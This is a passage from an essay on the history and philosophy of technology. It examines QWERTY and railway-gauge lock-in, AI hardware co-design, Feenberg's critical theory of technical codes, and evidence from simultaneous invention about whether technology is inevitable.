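The American economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked David's evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's experiments poorly designed and reported a claim that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had conducted them himself. They preferred a test that Earle Strong ran for the US government in 1956. In it, ten typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard needed more than twenty-five days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than a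 group who continued to train on QWERTY.

The time spent retraining matters even if Dvorak's keyboard is somewhat better. If it made people 5 per cent faster, someone who types for four hours a day would save about eleven minutes a day and need about two years of work to recover a hundred hours of training. Keeping QWERTY could then be sensible, whereas on the Navy's figures it would be a serious mistake.

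Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) separates the modest idea that the past influences the future from the "juicy version", in which people are stuck with choices that no longer suit them. Liebowitz and Margolis had already distinguished three degrees of path dependence in 1995. In the first degree, an early choice is costly to leave but is as good as any alternative. In the second, people later regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. In the third, the outcome is inefficient and some feasible arrangement would have avoided it. Liebowitz and Margolis thought only the third degree challenges confidence in markets, and doubted anyone had found an example.

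David replied in later papers that path dependence is a property of a process, whether or not the result is inefficient. Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl also defended him in 2009. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, thought their defence failed because they misunderstood what Liebowitz and Margolis meant by an outcome that people could have remedied.

This part of the dispute concerns economic policy more than the nature of technology. A government considering whether to impose a standard needs to know whether it could do better than the market. To show that a technology could have turned out differently, it is enough to show that early events decided between two equally good designs, which is first-degree path dependence. David nevertheless invited the criticism by calling QWERTY the wrong system, and the evidence for that is weak.

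Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested the idea in a laboratory, where people repeatedly chose between competing platforms. Peter Klein's *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (2009) reports that in sixty trials the subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a substantial head start. Hossain and Morgan concluded, in a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), that theorists worry about such traps far more than real markets justify. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a head start is enough to trap a market. But the experiment left out an essential part of David's explanation, the months that typists spent training their fingers.

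### Kay's rerun of history

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, argued that QWERTY's success was not an accident. In Sholes's machine the typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession. With 26 letters among 44 bars, some letters had to be neighbours. In *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, Kay (2013) showed that these neighbours are letters that seldom occur together in English. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, neighbouring letters occur in succession 146 times. With Dvorak's layout on the same machine, they would have done so 2,358 times.

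Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, repeated the test with *A Tale of Two Cities* and an 1896 Remington. A risky pair came up about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak's layout, and once every 14 with an alphabetical one. Kay concluded that if history could be rerun, QWERTY would beat Dvorak's keyboard every time.

These counts show that QWERTY suited the machine extremely well, but the reason for its design remains uncertain. Simanaitis (2025), in *QWERTY, DVORAK, KALQ, OR?*, reports that two Kyoto University researchers concluded the layout developed to suit telegraph operators, who were among its first users. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, examined about six hundred documents connected with Sholes and Densmore and found only a few minor references to the keyboard. They think the inventors were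 protecting a trade secret. That is possible, but the absence of a design rule from these documents is poor evidence that the inventors had one.

Kay's rerun of QWERTY's history also leaves out the keyboard's actual competitors. Dvorak's keyboard was not yet available in the 1890s, but buyers could choose the Ideal keyboard on machines without typebars, where QWERTY's protection against jamming had no value. To show that QWERTY was bound to win, Kay would have to show that Remington's typewriter was bound to beat those machines.

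Kay's own research contains good evidence of lock-in. In 1897 Underwood introduced a typewriter that let typists see what they were typing. Its bars were arranged differently, so QWERTY no longer prevented jams well, but Underwood adopted it anyway because typists already knew it. QWERTY was also a poor choice for Spanish. Kay counted how often four pairs of neighbouring letters occurred in a Spanish novel, using the pairs affected by the changes that produced the French and Italian layouts. The QWERTY pairs occurred 1,330 times, the corresponding Italian pairs once, and the French pairs never. Spanish speakers nevertheless use QWERTY, and Kay suggested that American manufacturers had not thought a separate version worth the effort.

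Kay accepts that he needs David's and Arthur's mechanisms to explain how QWERTY spread. In the abstract of an earlier draft, *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), he described his evidence as strongly supporting their view that QWERTY was path dependent. The change since then may be partly a matter of definition. Galbraith and Kay contrast deliberate design with the "random accident" they attribute to Arthur, but Arthur defined small events as those an observer's model leaves out. Even if Sholes had chosen the position of every key for a good reason, his choice would still have been a small event to an economist who knew only the supply and demand for typewriters.

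### Railway gauges

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a better-documented example. The economic historian Douglas Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that a railway gains more from a gauge when more of its connecting lines use it. A gauge is also a technique rather than a product, which fits Arthur's assumption that nobody owns the technologies.

George Stephenson took his gauge of about 4 feet 8 inches from the colliery wagonways of north-east England and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Isambard Kingdom Brunel preferred 7 feet for the Great Western Railway. In 1845 a royal commission held trials in which Brunel's engines performed better, but it still recommended Stephenson's gauge for new lines, mainly because Britain had about 1,900 miles of it and only 274 miles of Brunel's. These trials are stronger evidence than the Navy's typing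 experiments, because the commissioners had no stake in Brunel's gauge and recommended the other one. However, the trials measured only train performance, and the commissioners also had to consider the cost of building and converting lines.

Railways also provide something close to a real version of the rerun that Kay imagined. Engineers in different countries used much the same technology but chose different gauges. Ireland settled on 5 feet 3 inches, Russia on 5 feet and Spain on about 5 feet 6 inches, and those gauges still predominate there. The best width for a railway is unlikely to differ from country to country in this way, so the gauge was contingent, though the spread of steam railways across all these countries may not have been.

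Lock-in could also end. Railways in the American South mostly used a 5-foot gauge until 1886, when the companies moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track over about two days. They could do this because fairly few companies controlled the track and could agree on a date, and each would gain traffic from the North. The Great Western converted its last broad-gauge line in 1892. Typists had no comparable way to act together, and each would have had to retrain at her own expense.

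### Lock-in and closure

Closure, the end of disagreement over a design, explains how people settle on it, while lock-in explains why they keep using it, whether or not they like it. Historians establish closure by looking at what people wrote and argued, and economists establish lock-in by estimating what each user would gain by switching and what the switch would cost. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* treats a locked-in market as inefficient, but such a market is inefficient only if people would be better off switching together, even after paying the full cost.

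Closure and lock-in can each occur without the other. Mountain bike makers settled on certain frame angles but soon went back to varying them, so closure brought little lock-in. QWERTY was locked in despite continuing disagreement, as Dvorak and his supporters campaigned against it for decades and could not displace it.

The distinction helps explain why the diamond-shaped bicycle frame outlasted the Victorian groups that had settled on it. A recumbent bicycle broke the world hour record in 1933, and cycling's governing body excluded recumbents from its races the following year. That rule explains some of the diamond frame's persistence in racing, which an economist might attribute to the cost of new parts. A study of how much was due to lock-in would have to look at bicycles that people do not race.

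Arthur took his adopters' preferences as given, so he could not explain why some people wanted A and others B, which is the part of the history that constructivists study most closely. *Path Dependence and QWERTY's Lock-in* makes a related objection from within economics, that David reduced complex processes to lock-in because he neglected an older tradition concerned with institutions. Constructivists, however, had no simple explanation for why the thousandth adopter has less influence than the first.

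Economists also had difficulty with self-reinforcement. Kenneth Arrow (1994), in his *Foreword* to Arthur's collected papers, wrote that increasing returns had had "a long but uneasy presence" in economics since Adam Smith. Arthur rewrote his paper fourteen times in six years, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he had issued it as a working paper. Economists resisted the idea partly because they could not calculate which of the several outcomes possible under increasing returns would occur.

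The obstacle in STS was different. Most scholars in the field had rejected the idea that technology has a logic of its own, and a self-reinforcing process sounds like an example of it. Economists were used to explaining unintended results through the choices of many individuals, so they could describe self-reinforcement without suggesting that technology was beyond human control. Hughes came close to the same idea with momentum, and Callon with irreversibility. But most constructivists studied single disputes, where they could see people making choices but not how each choice changed the options of those who came later.

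Arthur's model is compatible with much of what constructivists believed. Every step in it is an adopter's choice, and either technology could have won. Yet after lock-in, no single adopter can change the result. A constructivist could have accepted lock-in without becoming a determinist, since it does not imply that technology follows a fixed course or that the best design wins.

### Chips and neural networks

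Increasing returns may also affect which ideas AI researchers pursue. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example was neural networks, for which researchers had worked out much of the mathematics by the 1980s. Training large networks requires a huge number of similar calculations at once, which ordinary processors did poorly. Graphics chips, developed largely for video games, did them well. In 2012, a network trained on two graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks quickly displaced other methods in the field.

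Since then, designers of chips and models have adapted to one another. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had fitted its V3 model to the H800, a chip that Nvidia made with slower connections to comply with American export rules. V3 passes each piece of text to a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and DeepSeek limited which subnetworks could be chosen so that the data would travel to no more than four machines. That year Nvidia also introduced Blackwell Ultra, a chip that speeds up an operation called attention. Transformers, the dominant kind of language model, use attention to relate each word to the others.

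This is the kind of interdependence David found between typists and typewriters, but it is not yet lock-in. Nvidia's own Nemotron-H models, also from 2025, replaced most of the attention layers with Mamba-2 layers. Nvidia reported comparable accuracy and up to three times the speed in use. An alternative to attention can therefore succeed on existing chips. However, Mamba-2 adapts an earlier design to rely on matrix multiplication, which those chips do exceptionally well.

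Lock-in is more likely for designs that cannot be reworked in this way. They need a different chip, and a manufacturer will hesitate to develop one without customers. Nobody knows whether any of these designs would be better than transformers. Researchers could find out only by testing them at scale on hardware made for them, but investors have little reason to pay for that hardware before seeing good results.

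## Feenberg's critical theory and the technical code

Andrew Feenberg disagreed with Winner's view that constructivists had little to offer critics of technology. He thought these critics needed the constructivist finding that designs could have been otherwise. Feenberg, an American philosopher, had studied under Herbert Marcuse, a member of the Frankfurt School. This group of German social theorists argued that both capitalist and communist societies used reason mainly to control nature and people. Feenberg wanted to keep this criticism while accepting the constructivist finding.

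Marcuse had aimed his version of the criticism at the sociologist Max Weber, who described modern life as the spread of calculation and control, leading to an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. As Feenberg explained in *Democratic Rationalization*, first published in 1992, Marcuse objected that Weber had confused two kinds of control. People in every society try to control nature, but managers have a special need to control workers who earn a wage and have little stake in what the firm produces. People can easily mistake a machine designed to control workers for one that serves only to control nature.

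In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), Feenberg argued that people could choose among different technologies and perhaps build "another possible industrial civilization". He found a "take it or leave it" attitude toward technology in two otherwise opposed theories. Instrumental theories treat technology as a neutral tool, while substantive theories, such as Ellul's, treat it as a culture that overrides all others. If technology as such is a system of control, people can escape that control only by using less technology. An instrumentalist sees fast food as a convenient way to get calories, whereas a substantive theorist notices that the family no longer eats together. Feenberg took such losses seriously but denied that technology in general required them.

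### How a technical code forms

Feenberg used the term technical code for the social interests and values built into the technical standards of a design. A code forms in four steps:

1. Technical requirements rule out some designs but leave several that would work.
2. An influential group selects the one that suits its interests or values.
3. Engineers and legislators write the choice into standards, training and law.
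4. Later designers take the standard as given, so it looks purely technical.

In *Marxism and the Critique of Social Rationality*, Feenberg illustrated the first two steps with David Noble's history of automatic machine tools, which cut metal parts. In one system, a machinist made a part while the machine recorded his movements for later use. In the other, programmers turned engineering drawings directly into digital instructions. General Electric offered the recording system but found no buyers. Noble argued that managers waited for the digital system because they were hostile to craft labour and hoped to do without it.

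The two systems were not equivalent, however. The US Air Force paid for developing digital control partly because it wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that a machinist could hardly cut by hand. Managers also got less than they had hoped for, since the digital machines still needed skilled workers. The case is good evidence that an interest influenced the choice, but weaker evidence that technical considerations did not determine it.

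### Steamboat boilers

Feenberg's account of American steamboats covers all four steps. After fatal boiler explosions in 1816, the city of Philadelphia consulted experts about safer designs. In 1837 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in the city, issued detailed recommendations. Boilermakers and steamboat owners resisted, and Congress passed no effective law until 1852. About 5,000 people died in steamboat accidents in the meantime. Passengers kept travelling, which the owners took as a sign that they accepted the risk. Once the law required changes such as thicker walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell dramatically. Feenberg concluded that what counts as a proper boiler depends partly on how much danger people will tolerate, which engineers cannot settle by calculation.

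A British comparison supports Feenberg. *State and the Steamboiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a complaint that boilers under factories, often run by inexperienced people, were not inspected at all, although the law already required inspection of passenger steamers. Boilers could explode in either place, so the danger alone cannot explain why the rules differed.

But the American delay was not entirely due to the owners. In 1816 nobody knew exactly why boilers burst, and the Franklin Institute had to test several theories, including a popular one that overheated boilers produced explosive hydrogen. The law of 1852 was also less effective than Feenberg's account suggests. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi after a hasty repair, and more than 1,100 people died.

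The last step took even longer. According to Invention & Technology's *Safety*, the first comprehensive standard for boilers was the code that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 1914 and 1915. Once a code is in force, firms no longer count thicker walls as a cost of safety, and making them thinner than the code allows to save money is a crime. Feenberg explained well why people stop noticing such a trade-off, but he went too far in inferring that the decision "was no trade-off of one good for another". Thicker walls cost money in 1852, and a cheaper, more dangerous boiler is still possible today.

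### Child labour

Feenberg used the British debate on child labour to argue against the claim that society must adapt to its machines. In 1844 Lord Ashley asked Parliament to limit factory hours. Factory owners thought the machinery required child workers. Sir James Graham, the minister responsible for the government's bill, warned that shorter hours for women and children would make it harder to recover the cost of machines and would be "fatal" in competition with foreign manufacturers. Yet children eventually left the mills for school, and industry did not collapse. Workers now started at a later age, with more skill and discipline, and designers came to take this for granted.

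In later writings, Feenberg added that photographs of child workers show machines adapted to their small size. The photographs are mixed evidence, because at least some mill owners employed children on machines that were too big for them. In one of the best known, which Lewis Hine took at a Georgia cotton mill in 1909, boys have climbed onto a spinning frame because they are too short to reach the bobbins from the floor.

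The change was also much slower than Feenberg's account implies. The Factory Act of 1844 let children start work at eight, though only for half days, and some British children still split their time between school and mill until after the First World War. The economist Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that new machinery and rising family incomes did more than the laws to reduce child labour in textile mills. If he was right, Feenberg gave too much credit to regulation, because technical change helped remove children from the mills, though Graham was still wrong about what the machines required. Britain also led the world in cotton manufacture in 1844, so its success does not show that a weaker industry could have afforded the same restrictions.

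### Minitel

Minitel was the terminal through which French telephone subscribers used Télétel, a state network. *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020) recounts that the telephone administration began a large trial in Brittany in the spring of 1981 and gave away hundreds of thousands of terminals. Its planners wanted households to consult databases. They made the terminal look like a telephone accessory because they feared that people would reject anything resembling office equipment. Many users instead used it to chat anonymously with strangers, often looking for companionship or sex. In *From Information to Communication*, Feenberg noted that most such systems in other countries failed, and attributed the French success to design decisions that allowed users to change what the network was used for.

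Users changed what the network was for, but they changed its technical code much less. *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* (Hart, 1988) reports that the administration controlled the network and could approve or refuse the private services on it. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* describes the network as a public platform for private innovation, on which people could also buy rail tickets or read the news. The administration charged for most of these services by the minute and shared the income with the companies that ran them, so both profited from long conversations. A demand that cost the administration money would have been a harder test of users' influence.

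### Bias without prejudice

Feenberg used the term formal bias for a disadvantage that a system produces by applying its own rules consistently, without anyone having to be prejudiced or irrational. A culturally biased test, for example, can discriminate against a group even if the people who set and mark it are fair. *The Rational Critique of Rationality* cites red-lining, in which lenders or insurers classify whole neighbourhoods as bad risks, and unprejudiced employees then apply the classification. Feenberg contrasted formal bias with substantive bias, which rests on a false belief, such as the belief that some races are less intelligent.

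Feenberg's instrumentalization theory describes how social values enter a design. In primary instrumentalization, people separate a thing from its surroundings and reduce it to its useful properties, as when loggers fell a tree and strip its branches and bark. In secondary instrumentalization, they fit it to a technical and social setting, as when building requirements determine the width and thickness of the boards. Feenberg argued in *Critical Constructivism*, a later restatement of his theory, that these are aspects of a single process, since loggers choose the tree with the boards already in mind. He was replying to the many readers who had taken them for successive stages. In 2017 he renamed them causal and cultural functionalization. The distinction let him agree with the Frankfurt School that technology strips things of their context, while denying that capitalist firms' way of doing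 so is the only one.

Operational autonomy is managers' freedom to make technical decisions without answering to the people affected. Managers use this freedom to choose technology that preserves it. An assembly line, for instance, lets them set the pace of work through the machinery and rely less on skilled workers, who might have resisted the next change.

### Why some biases last

This self-reinforcing process is the closest Feenberg came to explaining why some biases last for a century and others do not. If managers choose technology that protects their autonomy, they should give way more easily to demands that leave that autonomy intact. His cases fit this: steamboat owners kept control of their boats after 1852, mill owners kept control of their mills after child labor ended, and the French administration kept control of its network. Control from above, meanwhile, has survived many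 changes in what factories make and how they make it.

But the expectation does not explain why demands of the same kind succeed at different speeds. Americans waited thirty-six years for an effective boiler law, and removing children from British mills took far longer, although neither change threatened the owners' authority. To explain the difference, a historian would need to know what each change cost, who paid for it, and whether the law applied to every competitor. Congress could impose the same rules on all steamboats on American rivers, whereas British mills also competed with foreign ones. The concept of a technical code does not supply this information, and without the information a historian can again only infer a group's power from its success.

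Standards can also outlast their original purpose, as QWERTY did, so a critic who finds an old standard cannot assume anyone still defends it.

### Another industrial civilization

Feenberg's broadest claim was that technology can support "more than one type of technological civilization". His cases are weak evidence for this because changes in single designs don't show that long-run patterns can change too. Boilers became safer and people came to use Minitel more for socializing, but both changes happened within the same industrial economy.

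The Soviet Union industrialised without private owners, yet its managers controlled workers from above much as Western managers did. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg tried to reconcile this similarity with two other claims, that technological development is not deterministic and that engineers usually decide on rational grounds. He argued that the Soviet Union had adopted Western machines and management methods, and with them the bias that capitalist firms had built in. Engineers could decide rationally and still reproduce this bias because their disciplines already contained it.

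Soviet borrowing is well documented. In 1929, for example, Ford agreed to help build a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod. But the explanation sets aside the largest available test of the theory, and it leaves open why Soviet leaders copied Western factories instead of trying to develop something different. One reason was speed. Stalin warned in 1931 that the country was fifty to a hundred years behind and had ten years to catch up or be crushed, which is the kind of military pressure Dafoe described. Soviet leaders also wanted obedient workers, so their choices are poor evidence of what a democratic industrial society would have chosen.

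Worker-owned firms come closer to what Feenberg had in mind. He argued that nobody would see the assembly line as an advance in an economy of cooperatives, where workers would largely discipline themselves. However, the Mondragon cooperatives in the Basque Country, whose members elect their governing councils, made household appliances on assembly lines, though they also experimented with small work groups. Feenberg could fairly reply that these cooperatives had to compete with ordinary firms. But this would mean that redesigning machines is not enough, and his cases do not show how a whole economy could escape such competition. His claim remains possible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

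### Objections and replies

Feenberg's use of power to explain technology conflicts with Latour's view that power is an effect. Feenberg replied that capitalism is a structure that affects who can gain power. Like Marx, he argued that the market compels owners to act in certain ways whatever their motives, because those who refuse go out of business. This argument brings him closer to Dafoe than his rejection of determinism suggests, because it implies that competition limits which technical codes can survive.

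Critics influenced by ANT complained that Feenberg left no room for the agency of things. He answered that he recognised this agency but described it in different terms. A carpenter's tools, for example, shape what the carpenter can do, and pollution can harm the polluter. But he thought modern management deliberately reduces the agency of both workers and materials, so a theory should not treat them as managers' equals.

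Others found Feenberg's division between managers and subordinates too binary, because experts and the public also talk to each other. He cited Exxon, Purdue, Volkswagen and Boeing as firms whose autonomy had harmed the public. Volkswagen is an awkward example because it programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, so the harm came from evading a public standard, not from a bias within it.

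Jürgen Habermas, the leading second-generation Frankfurt School theorist, wanted to keep technical reasoning from taking over the rest of life, but he and his followers largely left design to experts. Feenberg thought this conceded too much at a time when people were already fighting over technical decisions in court and in the streets. The philosopher Martin Heidegger thought modern technology turns everything into raw material, and his defenders objected that better designs would not change this. Feenberg replied that Heidegger wrote so abstractly that he could not distinguish electricity from atom bombs, and that he offered little beyond a new attitude to the same machines. *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?* credits Feenberg with demystifying technology, but notes that he went much further by claiming that this could lead to a radical democratisation of society.

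Feenberg admitted that democratic publics can make bad decisions, and gave the anti-vaccination movement as an example. He contrasted it with the residents of Flint, Michigan, who noticed the colour and smell of their tap water and worked with a scientist whose tests found lead. Both groups were outsiders challenging experts. Feenberg had good reason to support only the Flint residents, because their water did contain lead, whereas the anti-vaccination movement rejected sound evidence. He could therefore make the kind of judgement that Winner had found missing from constructivism.

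Feenberg was also hopeful that engineers could often satisfy both sides of a conflict with a new design. His example was the electric car, which meets the demands of both commuters and environmentalists. But Électricité de France's plan for such a car had failed in the 1970s, partly for technical reasons. Electric cars reached a mass market only after lithium-ion batteries, which manufacturers first sold for portable electronics, had become much better and cheaper. Public pressure helped secure funding for some of that improvement, but it could not guarantee that a good enough battery was possible.

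## What simultaneous invention and convergent design show

Feenberg thought that technology could support more than one kind of industrial civilisation. The oldest evidence against him is that people who know nothing of one another often invent the same thing at about the same time. Historians call such an invention or discovery a multiple. Heilbroner and Ellul both relied on multiples, and the argument from them to inevitability runs as follows:

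1. People working independently have often made the same invention at about the same time.
2. This would rarely happen unless the knowledge and needs of the time had made the invention ready to be made.
3. Therefore, once an invention's prerequisites exist, somebody will soon make it.
4. The prerequisites are mostly earlier inventions, to which the same reasoning applies, so the general course of technology is fixed.

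The weakest step is from the second statement to the third, because it generalizes from the inventions people made to all the inventions they could have made.

### How common multiples are

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples, collected mainly from histories of science. In a 1924 review, *Social Change*, the psychologist Floyd Allport summarised Ogburn's view as that culture makes inventions "possible, and in fact inevitable". Ogburn was more cautious. He thought the steamboat was highly probable once people had boats and steam engines, but he could not say what would have made the wheel inevitable, since people had probably invented it only once.

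The list is also uneven. It treats Kant's 1755 sketch of how the solar system formed and Laplace's more detailed 1796 account as one discovery, and one mathematical entry pairs work from 1733 with work from 1840.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), he found 261 examples of multiple discovery and noticed that scholars had repeatedly discovered the phenomenon itself since the early nineteenth century. Merton called multiples "in principle the dominant pattern" in science and thought that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation. One of his reasons was that publication stops others from finishing the same work, so many discoveries that look unique would otherwise have been multiples. This is a fair point, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he could explain a discovery that nobody repeated as easily as one that several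 people made.

Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, extended the claim to famous inventions. Some were nearly simultaneous, such as the telegraph, where the US Supreme Court found that four inventors had worked so close together in time that none could have borrowed from the others. Others look more like gradual improvement, such as the sewing machine, which Walter Hunt invented about ten years before Elias Howe. Lemley also cited evidence that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent suits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. But patent owners sue only when two products overlap, so this figure cannot show how many inventions were made independently by more than one person.

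Lists of multiples also cannot show how common independent discovery is, because their compilers looked only for multiples. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy collected studies that started from a whole population of projects, papers or patents.

| What researchers counted | How they judged that two results were the same | Share with a double |
|---|---|---|
| Current projects of 1,947 scientists in 1966 | The scientists said that someone had anticipated them | 1.2 per cent so far, or about 2.5 per cent over a whole project |
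| Protein structures, 1999 to 2017 | Confidential records showed two teams working on closely related proteins before publication | 2.9 per cent |
| 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007 to 2011 | More than one paper introduced the term in the same year | 5.6 per cent |
| About 6.3 million successful US patent applications, 1996 to 2012 | The patent office ruled on rival claims to an invention | 0.02 per cent |

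The figure for technical terms is probably too high, since one author may have used a new term in two papers. The patent figure is probably too low, because inventors may never apply if they find that a rival has already filed. Clancy used other patent records to estimate that inventors reinvent at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions over a later decade.

Deciding whether two results are the same also takes judgement. Michaël Bikard identified 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that other scientists habitually cite side by side. INSEAD Knowledge, which describes his method, reports Susan Cozzens's finding that scientists decide together who shares the credit for a discovery. So some multiples may exist partly because later scientists chose to treat two rather different results as one.

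Clancy used these figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody publishes it in twenty years is 0.97^20, or 54 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it falls to 12 per cent. Clancy thought the higher rate might apply to important ideas, because more people look for them. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others.

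These estimates may understate how replaceable discoverers are, because scientists tend to avoid a problem when they know a rival is close to solving it, and some would have taken it up if the rival had not been there. But this applies only to problems that people recognise as promising. Clancy pointed out that an idea whose importance becomes clear only later may have nobody else working on it.

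### Simonton's chance model

Multiples would also be common if invention depended heavily on luck. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. About 264 apples would be grabbed by two or more people, 368 by one person, and 368 by no one.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this idea on the historical lists, using the Poisson distribution. If people make an invention *m* times on average in a given period, the probability that they make it exactly *k* times is *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. When *m* is 1, the probability that no one makes the invention is *e*^(−1), or 36.8 per cent, and the probability that exactly one person does is the same. The remaining 26.4 per cent is the probability of a multiple, an invention made two or more times. Since people make 63.2 per cent of the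 possible inventions, multiples are 26.4/63.2, or about 42 per cent, of those made.

| Average number of times made (*m*) | Missed | Made once | Made twice or more | Multiples as a share of inventions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94 per cent | 6 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 0.5 | 61 per cent | 30 per cent | 9 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 1 | 37 per cent | 37 per cent | 26 per cent | 42 per cent |
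| 2 | 14 per cent | 27 per cent | 59 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 3 | 5 per cent | 15 per cent | 80 per cent | 84 per cent |

Simonton reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that the distribution predicts almost all the variation in how many people shared each multiple on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's. In 1979 he examined 579 multiples and found that chance explained them best, followed by the spirit of the age. He concluded that many possible inventions never appear and that technical progress is largely indeterminate.

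However, nobody can count inventions that were never made, so the number of misses comes from the model. The calculation also gives every invention the same average, which Clancy's evidence on important ideas makes unlikely. Suppose half of all possible inventions have an average of 3 and the other half 0.1. People would then miss 48 per cent of all possible inventions, almost all from the second half, while 77 per cent of the inventions they did make would be multiples. Prominent inventions could therefore be close to certain even if obscure ones depended on luck.

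An invention missed in one decade may also be made later. If the average stays at 1 per decade, the chance that an invention is still missing after fifty years is *e*^(−5), or less than 1 per cent. The model therefore counts against the claim that inventions promptly follow their prerequisites, but not against the claim that they arrive eventually.

Some inventions appear long after the techniques they depend on. One example is the hourglass, which is in a database of more than 1,550 technologies that its compiler describes in Asterisk. Craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built mechanical clocks.

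### The telephone and the jet engine

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that Gray was working on such an invention. Both men proposed to carry speech by making an electric current rise and fall with the sound, rather than switching it on and off as a telegraph does. In Bell's main design, the voice moved a piece of iron near an electromagnet, while in Gray's it moved a rod up and down in a liquid, which changed the electrical resistance.

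Lemley notes that Gray's receiver was better than Bell's and that Bell had not yet made his telephone work. When Bell first transmitted clear speech that March, he used a liquid transmitter. The patent examiner later swore that he had shown Bell Gray's caveat, although he had previously sworn otherwise, so the two men may not have worked fully independently.

Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in Britain in 1930, and Hans von Ohain began work on his in Germany a few years later. Both ran engines in 1937. In each engine, a compressor forced air into a chamber where fuel burned, and the hot gas drove a turbine that turned the compressor. Both men used a centrifugal compressor, which flings air outwards, but the gas flowed along the shaft in Whittle's turbine and inwards towards it in von Ohain's. Later designers mostly abandoned the type of compressor that both inventors had chosen. Other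 German engineers soon preferred one that moves air along the shaft, and most large jet engines now use this type.

When people call an invention inevitable, they may mean its function, its design, its date or its use. The evidence is strongest for the function, since several people were trying to send speech along a wire in the 1870s. It is weaker for the design, as the transmitters and turbines show. The date can depend on small matters. Whittle let his patent lapse in 1935 because neither he nor the Air Ministry would pay the £5 renewal fee, and more official interest might have given Britain a jet engine sooner. Uses also vary. From 1893, subscribers in Budapest used the telephone to listen to news and concerts.

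Even the common function is weaker evidence than it seems, because the inventors had much else in common. Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire by using different tones. Whittle and von Ohain both knew that propellers become inefficient near the speed of sound. Lemley attributed the frequency of simultaneous inventions to shared demand, changes in the cost of materials, existing knowledge and the laws of physics. Only the laws of physics would be the same in every society. If two engineers who have read the same papers and hope to sell to the same customers invent the same thing, this shows that the invention was a likely next step for their society, but not that another society would have reached the position from which they started.

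Scientists seem to diverge when they lose touch. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations of enemy papers fell by 85 per cent relative to their pre-war share. Clancy recounts that the titles of papers published on the two sides became less alike each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years before he found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. These cases show that scientists worked on different topics, though each side might eventually have found the other's results.

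### What separated societies had in common

Societies with no contact provide a better test. People in the Americas had lived apart from those in Europe and Asia for more than 10,000 years when the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, yet both had farms, cities, states and writing. Farming also began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The timing is striking because people had lived without farming for so long, but a warmer and steadier climate may have been a shared cause.

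Writing shows how much a technology can vary even when its function is the same. People invented it independently only three or four times, by Asterisk's count, and their signs had little in common. Scribes in Mesopotamia were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mexico. They first used writing for accounts, while the oldest surviving Chinese texts mostly record questions to ancestors and gods. The Incas governed millions of people without writing of this kind and kept records on knotted cords.

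The wheel is a harder case for determinists. Mesoamericans put wheels on small figures, which may have been toys, but did not use them for transport. They had no large draught animals, and canoes easily carried heavy loads on the lakes around the Aztec capital. But these reasons do not fully explain why nobody used a handcart or a wheelbarrow on the region's paved roads. Europeans were also slow to adopt the wheelbarrow and did not use it widely until the Middle Ages, thousands of years after the cart.

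Determinists may reply that we can learn little about modern technology from such societies because they were not true technological civilisations. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, examined five ways of making this distinction in *No True Scotland* (2026) and rejected them all. If a civilisation is defined as a society with monuments, roads and an army, the finding that civilisations converged on these things is circular. A test based on surviving art favours people who built in stone. The Kushan, in what is now Pakistan, built wooden towers hundreds of feet high, which burned down after lightning strikes.

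Counting only societies that treated their members well would leave out everything that oppressive states invented. Resilience does not work as a test either, because well-equipped states sometimes fell to rivals without their technology. The last proposal, which Maas took most seriously, is to count only societies that prepared the way for the industrial revolution. But he pointed out that historians disagree about whether coal, population, printing or something else made that revolution possible, so nobody can say which earlier choices mattered. He proposed including premodern cases of both convergence and divergence and weighing each on its own terms.

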